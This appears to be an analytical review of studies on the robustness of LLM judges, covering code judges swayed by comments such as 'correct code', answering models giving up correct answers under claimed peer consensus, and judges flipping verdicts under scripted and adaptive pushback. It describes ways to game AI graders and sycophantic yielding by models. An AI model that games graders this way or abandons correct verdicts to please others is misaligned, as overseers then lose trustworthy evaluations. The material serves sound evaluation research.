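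Making the inserted sentences false had no consistent further effect. Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate dropped again, to 47.6%, but GPT-4o's rose slightly, to 23.4%. The interruption affected GPT-4o's verdicts more than the truth of the inserted sentences did. Penalizing the interruption may have been partly justified, since a model that brings up astronomy while answering a question about pop music could be malfunctioning. But GPT-4o was instructed to judge the answer, which hadn't changed.

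All the judges in this study had to give their verdicts without working through the question first, which is a serious handicap in mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected about a third of the right answers on GSM8K, and it would surely do better if it could solve the problems first. The results apply to quick verdicts, which are also the cheapest to run at scale.

### Programs that differ only on the surface

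Computer code allows a cleaner version of the reverse test, because a comment or variable name can change without affecting what the program does. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) used 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect human-written program for each problem. The incorrect programs run but give wrong answers. The judges saw the task and the program, without test cases or a reference program, and reasoned step by step before deciding whether the program was correct.

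Moon and colleagues then altered the surface in six ways. The table shows how often two of the judges accepted the Python programs.

| Change to the program | GPT-4o, correct programs | GPT-4o, incorrect programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correct programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, incorrect programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 37% | 64% | 19% |
| Comment "correct code" | 92% | 49% | 83% | 35% |
| Comment crediting an expert | 85% | 39% | 63% | 19% |
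| Comment crediting a beginner | 80% | 29% | 53% | 13% |
| Variables renamed to 24 random letters | 87% | 45% | 73% | 31% |
| One function that is never used | 78% | 33% | 61% | 20% |
| Comments that misdescribe the task | 61% | 18% | 49% | 15% |

A two-word comment claiming that the program is correct raised GPT-4o's false-positive rate from 37% to 49% and Llama-3.1-70B's from 17% to 42%. Claims of expertise had little effect on these judges. Changes of one or two percentage points could be noise, since one point represents two programs.

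Most of these changes affect how lenient a judge is, but it still distinguishes correct programs from incorrect ones about as well. Without any changes, GPT-4o accepts correct programs 48 percentage points more often than incorrect ones, and the gap stays between 43 and 51 points under all six changes. Claude's gap starts at 45 points and falls clearly only with the misleading comments, which reduce it to 34. The comment "correct code" widens it slightly. Such leniency matters when only one of the models being judged tends to praise its own work, or when the judge decides which programs are put into use.

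The result for variable names is surprising because random letters make code harder for people to read. Moon and colleagues suggest that judges take long names as a sign of sophistication. Alternatively, the judges may find less to object to in code they can't easily follow, and accept a program when they have no objection. This would also explain why they accept more of the correct programs, many of which they had wrongly rejected before. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

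Moon and colleagues found that adding one unused function to a program had no consistent effect, but adding more did. With eight in each Python program, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 53% of the incorrect programs, up from 37%, and 89% of the correct ones, up from 80%. The additions also made the correct programs about six times as long, so length alone may explain the higher acceptance rates.

Moon and colleagues also asked Gemini to write test cases before judging. This cut the average effect of the six changes on incorrect programs from 8.4 to 4.1 points, but accuracy on the unaltered programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%. All the judges named here date from 2024 or early 2025, and the study doesn't show whether a comment that calls the code correct still misleads their successors.

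### When elaborate form counts against an answer

In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), Lee, Hwang and colleagues found that judges rated plainly worded answers highest, emphatically confident ones lower, and hesitant ones lowest. This suggests that judges don't simply reward signs of confidence and effort.

The 2026 judges also penalize padding and an emotional tone. Their accuracy fell when either was added to the better answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo instead rewarded padding. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, its accuracy fell from 86% to 72% when the worse answer was padded and rose to 95% when the better answer was padded.

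The median 2026 judge kept only 20% of its verdicts after GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the better answer in an angry tone, and 56% after a cheerful rewrite. GPT-4-Turbo was instructed to keep the content, so most of the changed verdicts were due to presentation, though a loss of clarity may justify some of them.

Without any cue, the same judges nearly always choose the clear answer over the muddled one, which is reasonable when the two are equally accurate. Current judges therefore seem to reward clear, neutral and fairly brief writing. Looking more elaborate isn't enough to get an answer chosen, but a wrong answer might still benefit from being written in the style they reward.

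### Where the claim holds

Form matters most when the judge can't check the substance. A judge that doesn't know who appears in a music video can't work it out from the trace, so it has to rely mostly on how the trace sounds. In algebra, a judge can compare each step with the one before it, and the judges in *C2-Faith* caught most of the false steps, especially those containing symbols. The GSM8K results show that form can still matter on a checkable problem if the judge is weak and has no chance to check it.

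A stronger judge is less likely to be misled by a fluent trace from a small model, but it isn't less sensitive to form in general. Irrelevant sentences in a trace affected GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 far more than Llama-3.1-8B. Comments that misdescribed the task also moved GPT-4o by an average of 21 points, compared with 16 for GPT-4o-mini, and Llama-3.1-70B by 19, compared with 12 for Llama-3.1-8B. A more capable model may use more of the text it is given, including parts it should ignore.

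It is largely unknown whether a reference answer would help, because none of the judges in these experiments received one. Moon and colleagues leave the question open for code. In the closest tests, GPT-4.1 noticed missing steps better when it had the complete solution, and GPT-4 made fewer grading mistakes in 2023 when it had its own solution as a reference. Neither test varied the form of the answers, so a reference may make a judge more accurate without fully removing its preference for good form.

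There is good evidence that weak judges reward form over substance when they read fluent reasoning traces, and that older judges do so when they read code with a comment saying it is correct. This is not a general rule, since current judges often penalize padding and emphasis, and a trace can make a strong judge too strict. None of these studies tested the central case on a 2026 judge, which would mean giving it the same subtle false step in both a tidy solution and a hasty note.

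## Answers that claim agreement: the Formalism Trap study

In *The Formalism Trap*, a July 2026 study of 22,500 reasoning traces, Shehata and Li conclude that LLM judges mistake procedure and consensus for truth when a wrong answer is neatly laid out and claims that others agree with it. Their data support a narrower conclusion, that answering models often give way to a claimed consensus, and that some of the traces in which they do so get high scores for their use of evidence. The study can't settle whether the judge was wrong to give those scores.

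The social pressure fell on the answering models and could reach the judge only through what they wrote.

### The task behind the traces

The method comes from *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, May 2026), which tested whether claimed agreement among peers makes a model give up a correct answer. Shehata and Li took 100 texts each from GAIA (questions for general AI assistants), SWE-bench (software problems from GitHub) and Multi-Challenge (long conversations with users). The texts served only as background for a lookup puzzle, in which the model had to link three facts to find an ID while ignoring about 500 tokens of random log entries.

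In an invented example, the log shows that a request belongs to session A-17, that the session uses token K-42, and that the token has the signature R-903. The correct answer is R-903. The prompt also presents a decoy, such as R-118, as a preliminary guess.

The prompt then names up to five other models that will audit the answer. If it names two or more, it adds that they have unanimously settled on the decoy. It omits this claim when it names only one, and one of the 25 line-ups has no auditors. The auditors exist only as sentences in the prompt. With 300 texts, three answering models and 25 line-ups, the design produces 22,500 traces, including 900 from prompts without auditors.

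The next table shows how often the answering models were right. An answer counts as right if it contains the correct ID and doesn't adopt the decoy as its conclusion.

| Answering model | Background text | No peers | 1 peer, no claim | 2 peers agree | 3 peers agree | 5 peers agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | SWE-bench | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Multi-Challenge | 52% | 51% | 50% | 51% | 51% |
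| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 97% | 95% | 59% | 76% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 | GAIA | 100% | 96% | 43% | 50% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 | SWE-bench | 100% | 97% | 23% | 30% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4 | Multi-Challenge | 98% | 25% | 9% | 9% | 8% |

The decoy is in every prompt, including those without peers, so it can't explain the drop by itself. In most rows with a drop, accuracy falls at the first prompt that includes a claim of consensus. GPT-5.4 on Multi-Challenge is an exception, since its accuracy fell when the prompt named only one auditor. In most of those cases, the model gave neither the suggested ID nor the correct one. Peers hardly affected Claude Sonnet 4.6.

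Shehata and Li also propose a law that each additional peer lowers accuracy further. AlphaSignal AI's *How LLMs Compute the Right Answer, Then Match the Swarm’s Wrong One*, a newsletter commentary on the first version of the paper, objects that GPT-5.4's accuracy on SWE-bench rises again after two peers. In the September revision, Shehata and Li reply that the line-ups differ in composition as well as size, so the averages don't test the law. Line-ups in which every peer is the same model avoid this problem, but show no consistent fall in accuracy. GPT-5.4 was right in 35% of the SWE-bench cases with three Claude peers and in 47% with five. On GAIA, the figures were 53% and 43%.

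### Scores, labels and the dissonance index

A judge from a different model family than the answering model read each trace without knowing the line-up and gave ratings that included a score from 1 to 5 for the use of evidence. The July study has the same number of traces, models and kinds of line-up, uses the same models, and takes its scores from a "historical judge", so it uses either the same traces or ones made in the same way.

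Shehata and Li then compare the judge's score with a verdict on the answer, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The difference is the Evaluative Dissonance Index:

D = (score − 1)/4 − verdict

The division by 4 puts the score on a scale from 0 to 1. For a wrong answer:

- a score of 5 gives D = 4/4 − 0 = 1
- a score of 4 gives D = 3/4 − 0 = 0.75
- a score of 3 gives D = 2/4 − 0 = 0.5

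Shehata and Li use the term "evaluator capture" when D is above 0.5. With whole-number scores, a trace is captured if its answer is wrong and it gets a 4 or 5 for evidence. A right answer never counts as captured, because its D is at most 0.

To find out what captured traces have in common, Shehata and Li had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, describe the rhetorical moves in each trace, with access to the judge's scores and the outcome. Gemini produced thousands of labels, which a further automatic step grouped into 531 categories, such as "performative rigor" and "social conformity". A logistic regression then estimated how much each category changes the odds that a trace is captured.

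### What the regression found

The largest positive coefficients belong to labels about agreement with others, including social conformity (3.75), mimetic consensus fallacy (3.71) and social compliance (3.68). In a logistic regression, a coefficient of 3.75 multiplies the odds by e^3.75, or about 43, if the other labels stay the same. Adding the social conformity label to a trace with a 2% chance of being captured would raise that chance to 46%. Labels about procedure have smaller positive coefficients, such as 2.86 for procedural obfuscation. The label "systemic cognitive failure" has a coefficient of −3.88, which Shehata and Li take to mean that judges recognize an obvious breakdown in reasoning.

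They tested the regression on the held-out fifth of the traces, where it reached a ROC-AUC of 0.878. This is the probability that the regression predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen captured trace than for a randomly chosen uncaptured one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they trained on two benchmarks and tested on the third, the average ROC-AUC was 0.748. Shehata and Li conclude that the trap is the same in every domain and that judges put structural compliance above correctness, which covers the first two of their five propositions.

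Shehata and Li's other three propositions are that different line-ups of peers create different weaknesses, that several peers of the same kind make the trap worse, and that a mixed group doesn't remove it. They fitted a separate regression for each line-up, and the results are erratic. The largest coefficient rises from 3.17 with one Claude peer to 3.86 with five, but falls from 5.70 with one Gemini peer to 3.24 with five. The ROC-AUC is 0.90 when the peers are ordered GPT, Gemini, Gemini and 0.50 when they are ordered Gemini, GPT, Gemini.

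Small samples could explain much of this. If the design matches the earlier paper's, each of these two line-ups accounts for only 300 traces. A held-back fifth would contain 60, about five of them captured at the overall rate, and one captured trace could move the ROC-AUC by up to 0.2. A ROC-AUC near 0.5 means only that the labels don't predict which traces are captured. It doesn't show how many are captured, or whether mixed groups make capture more or less common, so it doesn't by itself support Shehata and Li's reading that mixed groups confuse the judge.

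### Did the judge make a mistake?

A trace can score high for evidence and still reach a wrong answer, because the score counts the facts the trace cites and doesn't rate the logic that connects them to the conclusion. The rubric in the earlier paper gives a 1 to a trace that cites no log entries and a 5 to one that cites all three facts.

Suppose a model works through the example above and finds R-903, then writes that all the auditors have agreed on R-118 and gives R-118 as its answer. A judge that follows the rubric should give this trace a 5, and the answer is wrong, so D is 1. The study would count the judge as captured, although the 5 is fair partial credit for correct working.

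A different trace might contain an invented log entry that links K-42 to R-118, presented in numbered steps with a claim that it has been verified. If the judge also gives this trace a 5, it has rewarded form over substance. D is 1 in both cases, so the index can't distinguish them. Some of the labels, such as "synthetic evidence fabrication", suggest that such traces exist, but they don't show how many of the captured traces are of this kind.

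In their earlier paper, Shehata and Li interpret a similar gap in the opposite way. They calculate it by dividing the evidence score by 5 and subtracting the accuracy. For GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench, with Claude and GPT-5.4 as peers in that order, the average score was 3.55 and the accuracy 21%, so the gap was 0.71 − 0.21 = 0.50. They take this as proof that the answering model found the correct solution and suppressed it to please its peers, which treats the judge's score as reliable. The July study instead attributes its gap to the judge, whose score it treats as unreliable.

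Both faults may occur in different traces, but the same high score can't be evidence for both. If the model found the right answer, the judge was right to credit its evidence, and if the judge was fooled, its score doesn't show that the model knew better. AlphaSignal AI makes a related objection to the earlier paper, pointing out that its measure of what the model had worked out internally is only an LLM judge's rubric score.

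The September revision also suggests that the score measures how much evidence a model writes down. With GAIA texts and no peers, GPT-5.4 answered every question correctly but received an average evidence score of 1.07, because its traces rarely showed its working. A judge that counts cited facts would have to score such traces low, whereas judging the quality of the reasoning would require guessing at the missing steps.

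It also matters whether the judge or a program gave the verdict. The July study sometimes describes the verdict as the judge's own, so that the judge praises reasoning it has itself identified as wrong, and sometimes as a deterministic measure. In the earlier paper, a program looks for the correct ID and the judge decides whether the conclusion adopts the decoy. If the judge marked the answer as wrong, the trace didn't mislead it about the result. If a program did, the judge may never have assessed the answer, in which case its high score doesn't contradict any verdict of its own.

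The judge's other ratings suggest that it usually noticed when a model gave in to its peers. When GPT-5.4's SWE-bench prompt included two agreeing peers instead of none, its average score for independent judgment fell from 4.91 to 1.99, and its score for noticing the conflict between log and decoy fell from 4.84 to 1.63. Even its evidence score fell, from 4.94 to 3.40. The judge classified 74% of these traces as having adopted the decoy. Some traces may still have fooled the judge, but these averages suggest that it didn't generally mistake consensus for truth.

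### Why the labels predict capture

The labelling model was given the score and the outcome, which together determine whether a trace is captured, so its descriptions could reflect the result. Some labels mostly restate that result. One is "evaluator capture" itself, with a coefficient of 3.43, and others have names like "accuracy paradox" and "metric accuracy discrepancy". A regression that uses such labels partly predicts the result from a description of the result, so the ROC-AUC of 0.878 is hard to interpret.

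A label can also have a large coefficient without influencing the judge. Only wrong answers can be captured, so any label that is more common among wrong answers will be associated with higher odds of capture. This applies especially to conformity labels, since a trace that adopts the peers' answer is wrong by definition.

Suppose that all traces with a conformity label are wrong, that 10% of the others are, and that the judge gives a 4 or 5 to 30% of wrong traces whether or not they have the label. Then 30% of the labelled traces are captured, compared with 3% of the rest. The odds ratio is about 14 (0.43 / 0.031), so the coefficient is ln 14, or about 2.6, even though the judge in this example doesn't react to claims of agreement. A fairer test would compare only wrong traces, to see whether those that mention a consensus score higher.

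The identity of the answering model causes a similar problem, because the regression uses only the labels. In the earlier paper, nearly all of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong traces score about 1 for evidence, as do most GPT-5.4 traces on GAIA and Multi-Challenge. If the July traces have the same scores, almost all the captured traces must come from Gemini 3.1 Pro or from GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench. Any phrase typical of these two models would then predict capture, even if it had no effect on the judge.

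The tests on held-back traces are also less independent than they appear. Each of the 300 texts occurs 75 times in the earlier design, once for every combination of answering model and line-up. A random split puts versions of the same text into both the training and the test set, which may be one reason the ROC-AUC is higher there than on an unseen benchmark. The unseen benchmarks aren't entirely new either, because Shehata and Li built the 531 categories from all three benchmarks before separating them, and all three use the same kind of puzzle. A value of 0.748 therefore shows that the labels carry over to different background texts, but not that they would carry over to mathematics, coding or essay grading.

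### The missing test of form

*The Formalism Trap* attributes capture largely to the form of the traces, but its evidence on form is indirect. Shehata and Li counted the code blocks, bracketed identifiers and list items in each trace. Traces with labels such as "performative" or "procedural" averaged 10.57 of these markers, compared with 7.85 for the others. The correlation between the labels and the counts is 0.16, so they share about 2% of their variation. The p-value is below 10⁻¹²⁰ because the number of traces is large, and it doesn't measure the strength of the connection.

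Shehata and Li use this result to show that the labelling model didn't invent the labels. The result offers weak support for the labels about form and none for the conformity labels, which have the largest coefficients but weren't counted as performative in the comparison. It also doesn't link formatting to the judge's scores. Some of the markers may measure substance, because a trace that cites the right log entries will contain more identifiers.

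Labels about structure were among the most frequent in the study, but Shehata and Li report that a label's frequency is not associated with dissonance. If elaborate form alone were enough to persuade a judge, we would expect these labels to predict dissonance best.

None of the traces was edited to change the substance while keeping the form constant, or the reverse, as the two-by-two design for measuring a cue requires. A direct test would take a trace that ends with the decoy, delete only the sentences that claim agreement and have the judge score it again. A second test could keep those sentences but turn the numbered steps into a hasty paragraph. If the scores stayed the same in both tests, neither the claimed consensus nor the layout would explain them.

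Shehata and Li could have used the traces without peers as a comparison, since the models had no consensus to report in them. The July study gives no separate capture rate for these traces, and its breakdown by line-up starts with one peer. The comparison would still be limited, because the models rarely got the answer wrong without peers. On SWE-bench, none of the three models did, so there were no wrong answers that could capture the judge.

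### The proposed filter

Shehata and Li suggest using the regression as a "Vigilance Filter" that warns an operator when a judge's score can't be trusted. The filter raises an alarm when the predicted probability of capture exceeds a threshold. The test set contains 4,500 traces, 396 captured and 4,104 not. The table converts the published rates into approximate numbers of traces.

| Threshold | Captured traces caught | Captured traces missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
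|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (default) | 281 | 115 | 690 | 29% |
| 0.98 (strict) | 10 | 386 | 1 | 91% |

At the default threshold, an operator would have to review about 970 traces, more than a fifth of the total, to find 281 captured ones. This is better than reviewing traces at random, of which 9% would be captured, but Shehata and Li still consider the precision unusable. They recommend the strict threshold, at which an alarm is nearly always correct. But the filter then misses 97% of the captured traces, so the absence of an alarm gives an operator almost no reassurance.

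A more basic problem is that the filter depends on labels from Gemini 3 Flash, which was given the score and the outcome when it assigned them. An operator who has both can calculate D with one subtraction and doesn't need a filter. But an operator who doesn't know whether the answer is right would have to produce the labels from the trace alone, and the published figures don't show how well the filter would work in that case.

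### The stated limitations

Shehata and Li acknowledge that the peers in their study were only simulated. They argue that models trained to follow instructions respond to a described peer much as they would to a real one, and that simulation avoids the unpredictability of a live discussion. This is reasonable for their purpose, since a model in a real group also receives its peers' messages as text, although a real peer might give reasons rather than just claim consensus. The difference matters less for the judge, which reads only the finished trace.

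They also concede that human coders would have been a better standard than Gemini 3 Flash. They point to the formatting counts as a safeguard, but the correlation of 0.16 makes it a weak one. Having people label a sample of a few hundred traces without seeing the scores would have addressed both the labels' reliability and their circularity.

The study also doesn't cover essays or advice, where operators rely on LLM judges most, because the index requires answers that are clearly right or wrong. The models' makers may change them at any time, so Shehata and Li expect the individual coefficients to become outdated but the index to remain useful. The index will be easy to compute for newer models, but what a high value means will still be unclear.

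### Which claims survive

The best-supported result is that two of the answering models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave far more wrong answers when the prompt claimed that their peers agreed on the decoy than when it contained the same decoy but no peers. The claim of agreement is therefore the likely cause. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 show that the effect isn't inevitable. All of these results come from one artificial puzzle, and models may be more or less easily swayed on tasks that are more common in their training.

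A trace with a wrong answer can still get a good score for evidence, as happened in about 9% of the July traces. At the accuracies in the earlier paper, about 7,300 of the 22,500 answers would be wrong, so these traces would make up roughly a quarter of the wrong ones. Anyone who relies on the reasoning score instead of checking the answer would accept them, even if the judge had applied its rubric correctly.

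The central claim, that claims of agreement and a formal layout cause judges to overrate wrong reasoning, remains a plausible hypothesis. The existing traces could provide a first test with little work. Because the puzzle has known facts, a program could check which of the captured traces cite real log entries and which cite invented ones. Only the traces that cite invented entries would count against the judge. Shehata and Li have said they will release the earlier paper's traces when it is published.

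## Telling a judge that others disagree

In the Formalism Trap study, a claim of agreement could appear only in the answer the judge was grading. In other experiments, researchers tell the judge directly what most people think before it decides, or contradict its verdict afterwards. Current judges mostly resist the first kind of pressure but often change their verdicts under the second. Whether that is a fault depends on when a judge should change its verdict.

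### When following others is a mistake

Suppose a judge chooses between two verdicts and is right 85% of the time. It is then told that three reviewers, each right 80% of the time, all reached the opposite verdict. Either the judge is right and all three reviewers are wrong, or the judge is wrong and all three are right. The table compares the probabilities of these two cases.

| Behind the claim | Judge right, reviewers wrong | Judge wrong, reviewers right | Chance that the verdict is right |
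|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent reviews | 0.85 × 0.2³ = 0.0068 | 0.15 × 0.8³ = 0.0768 | 8% |
| One review that the others copied | 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17 | 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12 | 59% |
| No review at all | 0.85 | 0.15 | 85% |

If the reviewers worked independently, the judge should switch. If two of them copied the third, they count as one reviewer, and the evidence narrowly favors keeping the verdict. If somebody invented the claim that they disagreed, the judge should ignore it. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the judge's own.

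A judge usually can't tell whether a reported objection is real or invented, and even a few invented ones can make unanimous objections unreliable. For example, three independent reviewers might check 900 of 1,000 verdicts, while someone invents a unanimous objection to each of the other 100. Real reviewers rarely all disagree with a good judge, so they produce only about 75 unanimous objections, of which 69 are justified. Of the 100 invented objections, 85 contradict a correct verdict. Altogether, 91 of the 175 objections are wrong, so the judge should still keep its verdict when told of one, even though nine in ten reviews are real.

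The judge's mistake is therefore treating an unverified claim as independent evidence. All the experiments in this section use invented claims, so a judge that never changes its verdict gets a perfect score. That judge would do badly for an operator who gives it real votes to use.

Giving a judge an argument is different from only telling it that others disagree, because the judge can check the argument for itself. A good argument deserves some weight even if the reviewer who supposedly made it doesn't exist.

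### A majority stated in the instructions

Claims that a majority prefers one answer were among the first social cues researchers tried on LLM judges. Koo and colleagues included them in CoBBLEr, a 2024 benchmark of six cognitive biases. According to Lukassen and colleagues, CoBBLEr found signs of bias in about 40% of comparisons, counting all six biases together. CALM tested bandwagon bias in 2025 but didn't specify which answer the majority favoured.

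In their retest, Lukassen and colleagues used 439 pairs of answers and added the line claiming that a majority preferred the worse answer, with the majority set at 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The table shows the excess (how many verdicts per 100 changed beyond what chance would explain), the excess when the added line was instead a neutral note about the assistant's job, and the change in how often the judge chose the worse answer.

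| Judge | Excess, claimed majority (95% interval) | Excess, neutral note | Choices of the worse answer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15 (11 to 18) | 4 | +17 |
| GPT-4o | 3 (1 to 5) | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 (0 to 2) | 1 | +1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 (4 to 9) | 2 | +8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5 (4 to 7) | 2 | +7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 (3 to 9) | −1 | +9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3 (1 to 6) | 2 | +5 |

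None of the five 2026 judges meets the rule for a bias, which requires the whole interval to lie above 5, but only GPT-6.1 Sol is clearly below that threshold. The other four are unclear, and their verdicts change mostly toward the claimed majority. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, the effect is clearly larger than that of the neutral note. These judges defer a little, which lowers their accuracy on these prompts by 7 to 9 points.

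GPT-4o's result has a different explanation, because the model seems to have reacted to the presence of the extra line rather than its content. It changed about as many verdicts with the neutral note as with the majority note, and the changes cancelled out.

Judges changed their verdicts somewhat more often when the claimed majority was larger. The median 2026 judge kept 93% of its verdicts when told that 60% disagreed and 89% when told that 90% did, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 86% to 75%. A judge that treats the claim as evidence should react this way, although there was no reason to trust the number.

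The typed decision models, which return probabilities instead of text, were much easier to sway. Five of the eight meet the rule for a bias, with an excess of 12 to 27. Two of these, Perplexity Decider and Clef, have an excess of 26 and 27 respectively, although they are built on Qwen3.8-27B, which has an excess of 6. Lukassen and colleagues can't say whether the cause is the additional training, the format of the request or the missing explanation. An operator therefore can't assume that a model built on a resistant judge will also be resistant.

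### Pushback after the verdict

In *Jagged Judges* (August 2026), researchers at Meta let a judge give its verdict and then challenged it. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google. The judges decided whether a response was safe, whether a statement was toxic, whether a machine had written a text, and whether an answer to a political question was hedging or refusing. The researchers drew the cases from six datasets and ran each task twice, once with two possible verdicts and once with a five-point scale, for a total of 14 tasks.

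The challenges have six levels, and each conversation lasts up to ten turns. At the first four levels, the judge receives the same kind of challenge every time. The table shows the share of verdicts that differed from the original after one turn and after ten.

| Challenge | Two verdicts, turn 1 | Two verdicts, turn 10 | Five points, turn 1 | Five points, turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mild doubt ("Are you sure about that assessment?") | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
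| 2. A counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| 3. A counterargument from an expert | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| 4. Three reviewers who all disagree | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| 5. Levels 1 to 4 in random order | 21.7% | 37.1% | 8.5% | 23.7% |
| 6. A model that adapts its arguments | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

The claimed consensus has the strongest effect on the first turn. It also flips more verdicts alone than in level 5, which mixes it with weaker challenges.

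The level 4 message normally includes a written argument from each of the three reviewers, produced by three different models, while level 2 has only one argument, so this result doesn't show that the consensus itself persuades the judges. Isolating the social cue would have required presenting three arguments without attributing them to reviewers, or citing three reviewers without including their arguments. Levels 2 and 3 are easier to compare because both present one argument, which level 3 attributes to a content safety expert with 15 years of experience or a similar authority. On the first turn, this attribution adds only about two points when the judge chooses between two verdicts and less than one when it uses a five-point scale. After ten turns, the difference is still below three points in both cases. Authority alone therefore had little effect here, and the three arguments may explain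 much of the effect at level 4.

#### Two verdicts or five points

On the first turn, judges with only two options flipped 1.5 to 3.5 times as often as judges using a five-point scale at levels 2 to 6, and about 30 times as often after mild doubt. Part of the difference comes from the definition of a flip. Any change between two verdicts counts, but a five-point score must move by at least two points, so a change from 4 to 3 isn't a flip. By the tenth turn, the gap had narrowed at every level and nearly disappeared at levels 4 and 6, because scores on the five-point scale kept drifting.

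The scale also affects the direction of the flips. When the judge chose between two verdicts, more flips went towards the stricter one, such as "unsafe", while on the five-point scale more went towards the lenient end. On a set of attempts to provoke harmful replies, 61% of flips were towards the stricter side with two verdicts, compared with 22% on the five-point scale.

The researchers suspect that lenient flips are easier on the longer scale because judges can move gradually. The judges' initial verdicts could also contribute, because a verdict of "safe" can flip only to "unsafe". If judges said "safe" more often when they had two options, more of their flips would be strict even if pressure affected both verdicts equally.

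#### An opponent that adapts

At level 6, a second model reads the judge's instructions, the case and the whole conversation, and writes each challenge to fit the judge's latest reasons. It may use any tactic, including moral appeals and reframing. To the judge, the challenges appear to come from an ordinary user. Scripted challenges have most of their effect early, but the adaptive model keeps flipping more verdicts and has flipped about half of them after ten turns.

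The paper reports a higher headline range for this level, 62% to 91%. It runs each case against three persuaders (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok-4.1 Reasoning) and counts the verdict as flipped if at least one succeeds. This reasonably measures what a determined attacker could do, but it overstates the risk from a single conversation. The range also describes averages for different tasks, so an individual judge's rate could be below 62%.

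Level 6 is mainly a test of persuasion. A judge that changes its mind after ten rounds of specific objections may have found one of them convincing, rather than yielding to the number of others who disagreed. Familiarity with the judge also had mixed effects. Claude Opus 4.6 flipped 70% of its own verdicts and 47% of verdicts by other makers' models, whereas Grok-4.1 Reasoning flipped 19% of its own and 36% of those by other makers' models.

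#### Consistent judges can be easy to sway

The next table shows how often each judge changed its verdict when given an identical prompt, and how often it kept its verdict under pressure, averaged over all six levels and all tasks. At level 6, a judge counted as keeping its verdict only if it withstood all three persuaders.

| Judge | Reasoning | Changed on repetition | Kept under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
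| Grok-4.1 Reasoning | On | 11.7% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | On | 5.3% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | On | 6.1% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 6.4% | 70% |
| Grok-4.1 | Off | 3.1% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | Off | 3.7% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Off | 1.1% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Off | 2.1% | 51% |
| GPT-5 | Off | 4.6% | 42% |

Claude Opus 4.6 almost never changed a verdict when it received the same prompt again, but it changed about half of its verdicts under pressure. Grok-4.1 Reasoning was the least consistent across repeated prompts and the most resistant to pressure. Repeating a prompt is therefore no substitute for testing a judge with pushback.

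The three most resistant judges are also the three that reasoned before replying. Two of them come from Google, so the difference could be due to the maker rather than the reasoning. The best comparison is between the two versions of Grok-4.1. The reasoning version kept 81% of its verdicts, and the other kept 65%. This suggests that reasoning helps, but it is only one pair of models.

### Are most of the flips mistakes?

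*Jagged Judges* reports that 56% to 63% of flips at levels 1 to 5, and 70% at level 6, were away from the correct label. The researchers conclude that a judge's tendency to please consistently outweighs accurate reassessment. The percentages alone don't support this, because a judge that is usually right has more correct verdicts than wrong ones to flip.

Let a be the share of verdicts that are right at first, and let r and w be the shares of right and wrong verdicts that flip. With two possible verdicts, the corrupting share of all flips is

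C = a·r / (a·r + (1 − a)·w)

If pressure flips right and wrong verdicts at the same rate, then r = w and C = a. Suppose a judge gets 600 of 1,000 cases right and pressure flips 30% of its verdicts at random. The judge loses 180 correct verdicts and corrects 120 wrong ones, so 60% of the flips are corrupting even though the judge has no bias toward wrong answers.

Readers can interpret the published share only if they also know the initial accuracy. The next table shows what a corrupting share of 60% would mean at different initial accuracies.

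| Initial accuracy | Corrupting share if flips were random | What an observed 60% would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Right verdicts flip 1.5 times as often as wrong ones |
| 60% | 60% | Both flip equally often |
| 70% | 70% | Wrong verdicts flip about 1.6 times as often |
| 80% | 80% | Wrong verdicts flip about 2.7 times as often |

The paper's main results don't include the judges' initial accuracy. A worked example in the appendix uses 60%, but its five cases are hypothetical. The researchers chose difficult cases for most of the datasets, so initial accuracy could be near 60%, but it could also be 75%. At 75%, the judges would be giving up wrong verdicts twice as readily as right ones, which would suggest useful reassessment.

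Accuracy still falls whenever more than half of the changed verdicts go from right to wrong, so an operator who challenges every verdict will usually make the results worse.

In three of the 60 combinations of dataset, scale and level, however, significantly more flips were corrective than corrupting. The researchers write that pressure lowered accuracy in the other 57, but the lack of a significant improvement doesn't show that accuracy fell.

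### Difficult cases and predictable flips

The researchers looked for cases that judges might find hard, which raises the flip rates. To measure this effect, they repeated one task with an ordinary sample from WildGuard, a dataset for judging whether responses are safe. The table shows the share of verdicts that flipped by the end of the conversation when judges had two possible verdicts.

| Challenge | Difficult sample | Ordinary sample |
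|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 28.0% | 19.6% |
| Counterargument | 17.9% | 12.6% |
| Expert | 20.3% | 12.4% |
| Three reviewers | 29.0% | 16.3% |
| At least one of three adaptive persuaders | 69.7% | 70.3% |

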